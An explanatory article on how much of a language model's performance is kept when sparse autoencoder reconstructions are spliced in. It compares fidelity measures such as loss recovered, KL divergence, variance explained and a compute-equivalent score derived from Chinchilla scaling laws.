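# How much of a language model's performance sparse autoencoders recover

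## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what does it mean to splice one into a language model?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that approximates the internal activations of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers mostly apply SAEs to large language models as part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network. Many of the directions seem to correspond to something a person can recognise, and a short list of recognisable things is easier to study than a vector of several thousand numbers. Researchers test how much the approximation error matters by replacing the language model's original activations with the SAE's approximation and measuring how much worse the model predicts text.

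### Prediction and its loss

A language model receives a stretch of text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Cross-entropy loss is the average negative log probability that the model gives to the token that really came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the text up to position $i$, and $y_i$ is the token that followed it. With the natural logarithm, the loss is measured in nats. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this loss, averaged over a context of 1,024 tokens, as its main measure of performance, and most work on SAEs uses a similar measure.

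Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5 at one position, 0.25 at the next and 0.02 at a third. The losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 3.91 nats, which average 2.00. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that spread its probability evenly over all of them would have a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8 nats. Because the scale is logarithmic, adding a fixed amount to the loss divides the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token by a fixed factor. An increase of 0.1 nats lowers that probability by about 10%, and an increase of 0.35 nats lowers it by about 30%.

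### Activations and the residual stream

The language models discussed here are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes their architecture in a way that most SAE research has since adopted. An embedding step turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each position separately. A final step turns the last vector into scores for the next token. The vectors computed along the way are the model's activations.

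The layers pass information to one another through the residual stream, a vector at each token position that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it through a linear projection and adds its output back in, so at any depth the residual stream equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

The residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the neurons below outnumber those dimensions by about a hundred to one. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent many more concepts than they have dimensions by giving each concept its own direction, which works because only a few concepts are active on any given input. The hypothesis would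 explain why so many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the problem that SAEs address. If the concepts lie along directions that no single neuron matches, those directions have to be learned.

However, the case for SAEs does not rest entirely on superposition. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be useful even if the model also represented some things in other ways.

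### The autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. Given an activation $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ dimensions, the encoder computes a vector $\mathbf{f}$ with $M$ entries, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. The decoder then turns $\mathbf{f}$ back into an $n$-dimensional vector $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, the reconstruction. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, an open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models:

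$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction in the dictionary, and the matching entry of $\mathbf{f}$ is that direction's strength in the sum. Direction and strength together make up a latent. The decoder also adds a constant bias, $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$, for every input. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the squared distance between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ over many activations. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 to 16 billion tokens of text per SAE.

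Nothing so far makes $\mathbf{f}$ sparse. Because an SAE has more directions than the activation has dimensions, one that was free to use them all could reconstruct every activation without separating the different things it represents. Its latents would then be as hard to interpret as the original vector. If only fifty latents out of a hundred thousand are active on a token, a researcher can at least examine those fifty. SAEs are therefore designed to keep few latents active, through the function $\sigma$, a penalty during training, or both.

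The earliest SAEs for language models set negative entries to zero (the ReLU function) and added an L1 penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of all the entries of $\mathbf{f}$. This works, but it taxes the size of each entry as well as the number of entries. Take an SAE with a single latent whose correct strength is 1, and set $\lambda$ to 1. Training then minimises $(1-f)^2 + f$, which has its minimum at $f = 1/2$, so the SAE reconstructs half of what it should even though a perfect reconstruction was available. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use this example to illustrate shrinkage, the systematic underestimation of active latents. (The penalty also needs a guard against a cheap trick: halving every entry of $\mathbf{f}$ and doubling every decoder direction would lower it without changing anything. The usual remedy is to hold each direction at unit length.)

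Two later designs avoid the L1 penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Because the experimenter chooses $k$, training only has to minimise reconstruction error. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, an entry of 0.3 becomes zero and an entry of 0.7 stays at 0.7. The number of active latents can therefore vary from token to token, which basic TopK does not allow. JumpReLU training penalises the number of active latents. This number changes in whole steps, so it provides no gradient for adjusting the thresholds, and training estimates one from the entries close to a threshold.

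Width, one of three quantities that describe a trained SAE, is the number of latents in its dictionary. It ranges from about 16,000 to about a million in Gemma Scope, and is 16 million in the largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4. Width can overstate how many latents are in use, since some die in training and almost never activate again. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest SAE with them.

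L0 is the average number of latents active on one token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. In *Gemma Scope 2*, the successor collection for the Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained their single-layer SAEs towards L0 values between 10 and 150.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures the error of the reconstruction as a vector:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}$$

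where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the mean activation over the dataset. An FVU of 0 is a perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than outputting the mean every time.

For a given training method and width, lowering L0 normally makes the reconstruction worse. Researchers therefore train a series of SAEs at different levels of sparsity and plot reconstruction quality against L0. The Gemma Scope release contains over 2,000 SAEs, counting each sparsity level separately. A fidelity score is hard to interpret without its L0. Getting the best possible curve is also not a goal in itself. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything perfectly with a single active latent, by having a direction for every possible activation, but would be of no interest.

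### Splicing

FVU can be computed without running the language model any further. Splicing brings the rest of the model in:

1. Run the model on a text up to layer $l$, and take the activation $\mathbf{x}$ at each token position.
2. Encode $\mathbf{x}$ into the sparse vector $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$.
3. Decode $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ into the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$.
4. Put $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ in the place of $\mathbf{x}$, and throw $\mathbf{x}$ away.
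5. Run the remaining layers as usual, with their weights unchanged.
6. Measure the cross-entropy loss on the text, and subtract the loss of the untouched model on the same text.

The Gemma Scope papers call the difference in the last step delta LM loss. If $CE(\phi)$ is the model's average loss when a function $\phi$ is applied to the activation at the chosen site, then delta LM loss is $CE(\text{SAE}) - CE(\text{Id})$, where Id is the identity function, which leaves the activation unchanged. $CE(\text{Id})$ is subtracted because the model would have that loss even if the SAE reconstructed the activation perfectly. Lieberum and colleagues averaged over 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, excluding padding and the special tokens that mark the start and end of a sequence.

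One can do this at several places in a block. Both Gemma Scope collections cover three: the output of the attention heads (before the linear map that returns it to the residual stream), the output of the MLP layer, and the residual stream after the MLP layer has added to it. The place matters a great deal. For Gemma-7B, an earlier Google model with a clean loss of 2.5426 nats on the evaluation text, Rajamanoharan and colleagues list results in the Gated SAE paper for ordinary L1-trained SAEs of about 197,000 latents. These three come from layer 20 and have similar sparsity:

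| Site at layer 20 | L0 | Loss after splicing (nats) | Splice cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 46.4 | 2.8922 | 0.3496 |
| MLP output | 43.2 | 2.5657 | 0.0231 |
| Attention output | 50.3 | 2.5457 | 0.0031 |

Splicing at the residual stream increases the model's loss about 15 times as much as splicing at the MLP output, and more than 100 times as much as splicing at the attention output. The residual-stream splice lowers the typical probability of the correct token from about 7.9% to 5.5%, while the attention splice barely changes it.

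Across Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues found that splicing in a sparse autoencoder consistently harmed performance more at the residual stream than at attention or MLP layers, although FVU was roughly the same at all three sites. They conjecture that this is because the residual stream carries everything earlier layers have computed to the later layers, so a splice there replaces all of it at once. An attention or MLP layer adds one term to a long sum, and a splice there leaves the other terms intact, so even a large error in that term is usually a small error in the total. McDougall and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 3.

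There are exceptions at layer 27 of Gemma-7B. Splicing at the MLP output raised the loss by at least 1.17 nats in every listed run. This was an unfavourable test, because that output matters far more than most (setting it to zero raises the loss to 26 nats) and training had left fewer than 2% of the SAEs' latents alive. At the attention output of the same layer, splicing *lowered* the loss, from 2.54 to 2.40 nats in one run. Rajamanoharan and colleagues traced this to their dataset, which differed from the one Google had used to train Gemma. On their text, the model did better even with that attention output fixed at its average value. The measured change in loss therefore depends partly on the text, and a decrease does not mean that the SAE has improved the model in general.

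Splicing tests whether the reconstruction preserves the parts of the activation that the model uses. FVU weighs errors only by their size, but the model's later layers may ignore a large error in one direction and be badly disrupted by a small one in another. On GPT-2 small, for example, Gao and colleagues compared SAEs with equal L0 and equal squared error, and found that TopK SAEs damaged the model's predictions less than SAEs with other activation functions.

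The test doesn't measure whether anyone can interpret the latents. The identity function would pass it perfectly, so the result is informative only alongside L0. Lieberum and colleagues caution that the field has no agreed measure of SAE quality.

An increase in loss of 0.35 nats is hard to judge without a reference point. The usual scale compares the increase from splicing in the SAE with the increase from replacing the activation with zeros. On that scale, the 16-million-latent SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4's residual stream scores 98.2%. The same SAE scores 10% when measured by the share of GPT-4's pretraining compute needed to train a model with the same loss as the spliced model.

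## Why do the usual fidelity scores come out above 90 per cent?

The usual score compares an SAE's reconstruction with setting the model's residual stream to zero. Zeroing the stream makes the model predict text about as badly as random guessing, so almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Variance explained, the other common score, is high because in many models a single direction accounts for most of the variance in the activations, and SAEs reproduce that direction almost perfectly.

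### The measures in common use

Let $L_{\text{orig}}$ be the model's clean loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ its loss after splicing, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ its loss after zero ablation, which replaces the activation with the zero vector. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the original and spliced models give to each possible next token.

| Measure | Formula | Perfect reconstruction | Other values |
|---|---|---|---|
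| Splice cost (delta loss) | $L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{orig}}$ | 0 | 1 means that the loss rose by one nat; no upper limit |
| KL divergence | $\sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$, averaged over positions | 0 | 1 means that the outputs diverge by one nat on average; no upper limit |
| Loss recovered | $1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{orig}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}}$ | 1 | 0 means as bad as zero ablation |
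| Variance explained | $1 - \mathrm{FVU}$ | 1 | 0 means no better than always outputting the mean activation |

Neither of the last two scores has to lie between 0 and 100%. Loss recovered is negative if the reconstruction raises the loss more than zero ablation does, and it exceeds 100% if splicing it in lowers the loss. The run at layer 27 of Gemma-7B that lowered the loss to 2.40 nats scores about 126%, because zero ablation there gives a loss of 3.08.

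### Splice cost and KL divergence

Researchers sometimes treat splice cost and KL divergence as the same measure. They often agree, but they answer different questions. Both are averages of the same quantity, the log ratio between the original model's probability for a token and the spliced model's. Splice cost averages it over the tokens that really occur, and KL divergence averages it over the tokens that the original model expects. If $d$ is the true distribution of the next token:

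$$\text{splice cost} = \mathbb{E}_{v\sim d}\left[\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}\right] \qquad\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\left[\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}\right]$$

The two are equal if the original model's probabilities match the true ones. No real model's do.

The confusion probably comes from a correct identity about something else. As *Fine-tuning of Language Models with Discriminator* (2018) notes, cross-entropy loss and the KL divergence from the data to the model differ only by the entropy of the data, which is a constant. If the target puts all its probability on the one token that occurred, that entropy is zero and the two are equal, as *Representation Noising* (2024) shows. But these identities compare a model with the data. Subtracting one loss from the other gives

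$$\text{splice cost} = \mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,q) - \mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,p),$$

and the difference between two models' distances from the data is not, in general, the distance between the models.

Suppose a position has only two possible next tokens, each occurring half the time. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the spliced model gives them 0.5 each. Splicing lowers the cross-entropy loss by 0.51 nats because it happens to correct the original model's overconfidence. The output has still changed considerably, and the KL divergence is 0.37 nats. If the tokens had occurred 90% and 10% of the time, the increase in loss and the KL divergence would both be 0.37 nats.

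KL divergence is the better test of whether the spliced model still behaves like the original, because it is never negative, so an accidental improvement on one token can't cancel damage on another. The increase in loss from splicing is a better measure of how well the spliced model predicts text and, unlike KL divergence, can be compared with the losses of other language models.

KL divergence and splice cost usually move together. Gao and colleagues found that both had a clean power-law relationship with squared reconstruction error among SAEs with the same L0 but different widths, though the relationship could break when they changed the number of active latents after training. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) briefly fine-tuned SAEs to reduce KL divergence along with squared error, and their splice cost fell too.

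### A very large denominator

Suppose a model has a loss of 2 nats, which rises to 3 when an SAE is spliced in and to 13 when the activation is set to zero. Loss recovered is

$$1 - \frac{3-2}{13-2} = \frac{10}{11} \approx 91\%.$$

Yet the model's loss has risen by one nat, which means the typical probability of the correct token has fallen from 13.5% to 5.0%. The score is still high because one nat is small relative to the denominator of 11 nats.

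Real denominators are often larger. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the 2024 conference version of the Gated SAE paper by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, lists the loss after zero ablation at several layers of two models. Setting the residual stream to zero raises the loss of Gemma-7B from 2.54 nats to between 12.5 and 30.4, depending on the layer, and that of Pythia-2.8B from 1.97 to between 10.5 and 27.9.

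Uniform guessing over Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens would give a loss of 12.45 nats. Zero ablation at layer 27 gives almost exactly this loss because layer 27 is Gemma-7B's last layer, so the zero vector goes straight to the output step, which then gives every token the same score. For Pythia, uniform guessing would give a loss of about 10.8 nats. Zero ablation at several of the earlier layers gives a much higher loss than uniform guessing, which means that the ablated model assigns high probability to wrong tokens.

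The size of the denominator also makes scores from different parts of a model hard to compare. Combining the zero-ablation losses with the splice costs given earlier for layer 20 of Gemma-7B produces these scores:

| Site at layer 20 | Splice cost (nats) | Increase under zero ablation (nats) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.3496 | 17.05 | 97.9% |
| MLP output | 0.0231 | 0.15 | 84.1% |
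| Attention output | 0.0031 | 0.03 | 89.7% |

Splicing in the residual-stream SAE raises the loss by far the most, yet that SAE gets by far the highest score. Zeroing a single attention or MLP output usually raises the loss very little, so even a tiny increase from splicing in an SAE there is large by comparison and lowers the score. The MLP output of layer 27 is an exception, because zeroing it raises the loss by 23.6 nats. Splicing in the best SAE there raises the loss by about 1.17 nats, which cuts the typical probability of the correct token by more than two thirds, but the SAE still scores 95%. The attention SAE at layer 20 raises the loss by less than a three-hundredth as much and scores lower. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore suggest that reporting the increase from splicing in nats may be more informative.

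Splicing a sparse autoencoder into the residual stream at layer 20 could raise the model's loss by 1.7 nats and still score 90%. The typical probability of the correct token would then fall from 7.9% to 1.4%.

Replacing a language model with a much smaller one can also score above 90%. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports the loss of several Pythia models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model with 6.9 billion parameters had a loss of 2.97 nats, and the one with 1.4 billion had a loss of 3.19. With uniform guessing as the zero point, swapping the larger model for the smaller "recovers" 97% of the loss. Even the 70-million-parameter model, with a loss of 4.54 nats, recovers 80%. Splicing Delisle and Tan's own SAE into the 6.9-billion-parameter model raises its loss by 0.24 nats, which also scores 97% but is slightly worse than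 the 0.22-nat increase from switching to the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Leo Gao and his colleagues proposed their compute scale to capture comparisons of this kind.

### Zero ablation and mean ablation

An alternative to zero ablation is mean ablation, which replaces every activation with the average activation over a dataset. Later layers then receive a roughly typical vector that contains no information about the particular text. Rajamanoharan and colleagues consider this a better-justified zero point. As L0 approaches zero, an SAE outputs only its constant bias, and the best constant is the mean. Such an SAE ought to score about 0%, because its output carries no information about individual activations. It does score about 0% when the baseline is mean ablation, but it gets a positive score when the baseline is zero ablation.

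Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, report both versions for ten residual-stream SAEs. Five of them are enough to show the pattern:

| Model and layer | Width | L0 | Recovered, zero ablation | Recovered, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 768 | 35.2 | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 3,072 | 42.4 | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 12,288 | 43.9 | 97.1% | 95.8% |
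| GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 98,304 | 43.9 | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 3 | 16,384 | 43.2 | 98.3% | 97.9% |

Both scores in a row of the table are based on the same loss increase from splicing in the SAE, so we can use them to compare the damage done by the two ablations. For the narrowest GPT-2 SAE, the score falls 8.5 points short of 100% against zero ablation and 12.4 points short against mean ablation, so mean ablation raises the loss about 69% (8.5/12.4) as much as zero ablation does. The other GPT-2 SAEs give similar ratios. An SAE that ignored its input and always output the mean would therefore score about 31% against zero ablation at this site. For Pythia-410M, it would score just under 20%.

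Using mean ablation as the baseline fixes a real flaw in zero ablation, but it changes the scores surprisingly little. For GPT-2, it multiplies the shortfall from 100% by about 1.5, so a score of 98% becomes 97%. The mean baseline is still very easy for an SAE to beat, because fixing the residual stream at its mean makes the model's predictions independent of the text and raises its loss by several nats.

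### What loss recovered is good for

Loss recovered is easy to calculate. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes three passes through the language model: one with the original activations, one with the SAE's reconstruction and one with zeros. The first and third don't involve the SAE, so each further SAE at the same site needs only one more pass over the same text. The compute scale also requires the losses of other, smaller language models, and for many models nobody outside the developer has a suitable series of smaller models.

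Loss recovered also ranks SAEs correctly when they are compared at the same site of the same model on the same text. The denominator is then constant, so the score is a decreasing linear function of the increase in loss from splicing in the SAE. The same is true of the version with mean ablation. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that their plots would look identical under any of these measures except for the labels on the vertical axis. Their finding that Gated SAEs reconstruct better than ordinary ones at equal sparsity therefore doesn't depend on the baseline.

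Good SAEs have similar scores near the top of the scale, which can make their ranking look less important than it is. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists six baseline SAEs for Pythia-160M with loss recovered between 95.6% and 97.0%. At a fixed site, the increase in loss from splicing in the SAE is almost 50% larger at the lower score than at the higher one. SAEs with similar scores can also differ in other ways. On a test of whether removing a few latents can rid a classifier of a spurious correlation, the same six range from −0.27 to 0.20.

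Converting a score back into nats requires only the clean loss and the ablated loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported both for Gemma-7B, which made the calculations above possible. When a paper gives only the percentage, readers cannot tell how much the SAE raised the loss.

### Different formulas under similar names

Scores with similar names can use different denominators. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from February 2026, reports a quantity called $CE_{rec}$:

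$$CE_{rec} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{orig}}}{L_{\text{orig}}}$$

$CE_{rec}$ divides the increase in loss by the original loss instead of by the increase under ablation. A score of 1 still means no damage, but 0 means that the loss has doubled. In the example with losses of 2, 3 and 13, $CE_{rec}$ is 50%, while ordinary loss recovered is 91%. $CE_{rec}$ also depends on the model's original loss, so the same one-nat increase would score 75% if the original loss were 4. According to the log, its numbers should not be compared with those in other papers without converting them.

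A loss-recovered percentage is hard to interpret without its formula. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) uses the standard zero-ablation formula, but its headline figure is a ratio of two such scores. The paper's most compressed SAE for Qwen2.5-3B, an open model from Alibaba, retains 84% of the loss recovered by an ordinary SAE. If the ordinary SAE scored 95%, the compressed one would score about 80%. The "Loss Recovered" formula in *Domain Specific SAEs*, a post about training SAEs on narrow subjects such as high-school biology, also includes the model's loss with a general-purpose SAE spliced in.

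### Why variance explained can mislead more

Variance explained does not measure how the reconstruction affects the language model's predictions. It is also a poor measure of how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations if most of their variation lies along one direction.

In the middle layers of many models, some activations contain massive values, concentrated in a few dimensions and at a few token positions, often the first token of a text. Because variance depends on squared distances from the mean, a few such outliers can account for most of it. Delisle and Tan measured the first principal component (the direction along which activations vary most) in ten models and found that it accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

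If $w_1$ is that direction's share of the variance, the total error splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}}$ is the fraction of variance the SAE leaves unexplained along the dominant direction, and $\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}$ is the same fraction for all other directions combined. If the dominant direction holds 99% of the total variance, an SAE that reproduces it perfectly explains 99% of the total, even if it does no better than predicting the mean in every other direction.

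The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained reproduce the dominant direction almost perfectly, and it contributes less than 0.3% of the total error. The first term therefore nearly vanishes, and the error in the rest of the activation is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the reported error. That factor is roughly 890 for Qwen-2.5-7B, where the SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance but miss 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

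The table compares this with the increase in loss from splicing in the SAE, for three of their models. All the SAEs are TopK with 64 active latents, at a middle layer. The total for Gemma-2-9B is calculated from the formula above.

| Model | Share of variance in the dominant direction | Total variance explained | Other variance missed | Splice cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33% | 0.115 |
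| GPT-2 small | 97.0% | 99.6% | 14% | 0.081 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | about 94% | 21% | 0.080 |

The SAE for Qwen explains nearly all of the total variance, while the one for Gemma explains the least, leaving more than a hundred times as much unexplained as Qwen's. Yet the SAE for Qwen increases the model's loss the most when its reconstruction is spliced in. Losses from models with different tokenisers aren't strictly comparable, but it would be hard to guess any of the increases from the variance explained. These SAEs are also small, with only four times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, so wider ones would probably miss less.

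*Your SAE looks solved* describes a similar case in Pythia-410M. An SAE at layer 12 with eight active latents explained 96.1% of the variance, but splicing it in raised the loss by 76.5%. An SAE for the smaller Pythia-70M explained only 80.7% and raised the loss by 66%. The larger model's activations had about 18 times as much variance per token, so its SAE's error was a smaller share of the total despite being nearly four times as large in absolute terms. The comparison between the models is weak evidence because the uncertainty ranges overlap and the SAEs were badly undertrained. In a repeat with 32 active latents and ten times as much training data, the larger model did slightly better. But the mismatch between explained variance and loss in Pythia-410M doesn't depend on comparing the two models.

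The log also contains a simple explanation for such gaps. If $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the reconstruction error and $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation, then for small errors the change in loss is approximately $\mathbf{g}^\top\boldsymbol{\delta}$, which doesn't include the variance of the activations.

The inflation of variance explained depends heavily on how researchers prepare the activations. Delisle and Tan checked several public collections of SAEs, dividing the unexplained fraction outside the dominant direction by the total unexplained fraction. A ratio close to 1 means almost no inflation, and the median in Gemma Scope was close to 1. The median was 2.1 in Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 in Qwen Scope, a collection for Alibaba's Qwen models. But the developers of Qwen Scope had left out activations of extreme size during training, and when Delisle and Tan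 excluded about 0.8% of activations on similar grounds, the ratio fell to about 1.03. For one GPT-2 SAE from OpenAI, the ratio was 10.9 on the raw activations and 1.03 after rescaling each activation to a standard size, as Gao and colleagues do before encoding.

Leaving out the first token of each text is a simpler precaution, but it doesn't always work. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, where massive activations also occur at later positions, the share stays at 99.7%.

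## How is a spliced model's loss converted into a share of training compute?

The conversion uses a scaling law, an equation fitted to many training runs that relates a language model's loss to its training compute. The equation is used to calculate the compute needed to reach the spliced model's loss, which is then divided by the compute needed to reach the original model's loss. The result is the compute-equivalent score. It depends on the gap between the original loss and the lowest loss that any amount of training could reach, which is hard to estimate, especially for the largest models.

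### Where the idea came from

When Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced their Gated SAE paper on the Alignment Forum in April 2024, Leo Gao asked in the comments why they had used zero ablation as their baseline. In his own experiments, zeroing the activations had completely ruined the loss. He guessed that GPT-2 would recover about 90% of GPT-4's loss on such a scale, although it has only a tiny fraction of GPT-4's capabilities. He suggested instead measuring how much compute efficiency was lost.

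Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the paper, replied. Nanda agreed that zero ablation was a poor baseline and liked the suggestion, but warned that it is hard to get scaling laws precise enough. Conmy understood the measure as how much less compute it would take to train a different language model to the same loss as the spliced one. He thought it a useful supplement to loss recovered but too demanding to replace it, because it requires information about smaller language models, not just the SAE. Gao answered that smaller models take little compute compared with the large one, and that many model families already include them.

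Conmy also worried that compute scores would not carry over from one site to another, because splicing raises the loss by very different amounts at different sites. Gao replied that any measure based on reconstruction has this problem, because different parts of a model hold information of different importance. Conmy then withdrew the objection because one could rescale the compute figure for each site. Rajamanoharan and colleagues revised their paper on 30 April to include the losses themselves, so readers could convert them to whatever scale they preferred.

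### The GPT-4 measurement

Later that year, Gao and colleagues also used the compute scale. They trained their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, on GPT-4's activations from 40 billion tokens. The activations came from the residual stream five sixths of the way through the network. They chose a late layer because it should contain many features without yet being specialised for predicting the next token. Every text was 64 tokens long.

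With this SAE spliced in, GPT-4 had the same loss as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The loss recovered, measured against zero ablation, was 98.2%, which Gao and colleagues report only in a footnote, for completeness.

The team ran out of compute before training had converged, so an SAE of this width could reach more than 10%. But the short texts, at 64 tokens each, may have made the test easier. Gao and colleagues found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, perhaps because the residual stream holds more features by then. They also acknowledge that 64 tokens may be too few to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

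The passage reporting the 10% figure doesn't give the increase in loss in nats or the curve used to convert it. OpenAI's team had a series of smaller models with GPT-4's architecture and training setup, so they could have compared the spliced model's loss with theirs. Researchers outside OpenAI have to start from a published scaling law.

### Deriving the conversion

The most widely used law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and described the final loss of a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens as a sum of three terms:

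$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. Their sum, $R = L - E$, is the reducible loss. Researchers usually call the formula the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model that the team trained to test their results.

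Training a model takes approximately $C = 6ND$ floating-point operations (FLOP), where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and computing the gradients takes about four more.

A developer with a fixed budget $C$ can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. To find the best split, substitute $D = C/(6N)$ into the law and set the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero. This gives

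$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

If the two exponents are similar, the best split therefore makes the two penalties similar too. Solving for $N$ and $D$ gives the formulas that Hoffmann and colleagues use for the compute-optimal model:

$$N_{\text{opt}} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}} \qquad D_{\text{opt}} = G^{-1}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}} \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

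When these go back into the law, both penalties turn out to shrink as the same power of compute. They can then be combined into a single term:

$$L = E + kC^{-\gamma} \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta} \qquad k = 6^{\gamma}\left(AG^{-\alpha} + BG^{\beta}\right)$$

So a compute-optimal model with reducible loss $R$ needed compute of $(k/R)^{1/\gamma}$. If splicing in an SAE raises the loss by $d$ nats, the reducible loss becomes $R + d$, and a compute-optimal model with that loss would need $(k/(R+d))^{1/\gamma}$. Dividing the second amount by the first cancels $k$ and leaves the score:

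$$f = \left(\frac{R}{R+d}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

The formula has three inputs: the increase in loss from splicing, the reducible loss and the exponent. The first is easy to measure, but the other two come from the scaling law's constants, which have caused problems in the past.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the fit. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. The published constants fitted these runs badly, partly because of rounding. The original paper printed $\beta$ as 0.28, while comments in its source file gave 0.2849, and the rounding inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a training set of 100 billion tokens. The fit was also poor because the optimisation routine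 had stopped too early, as the original team later confirmed.

| Constant | Original fit, unrounded | Refit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| $A$ | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| $\alpha$ | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| $B$ | 410.7 | 2,085.43 (1,293.23) |
| $\beta$ | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
| $1/\gamma$ (author's own arithmetic) | 6.46 | 5.61 |

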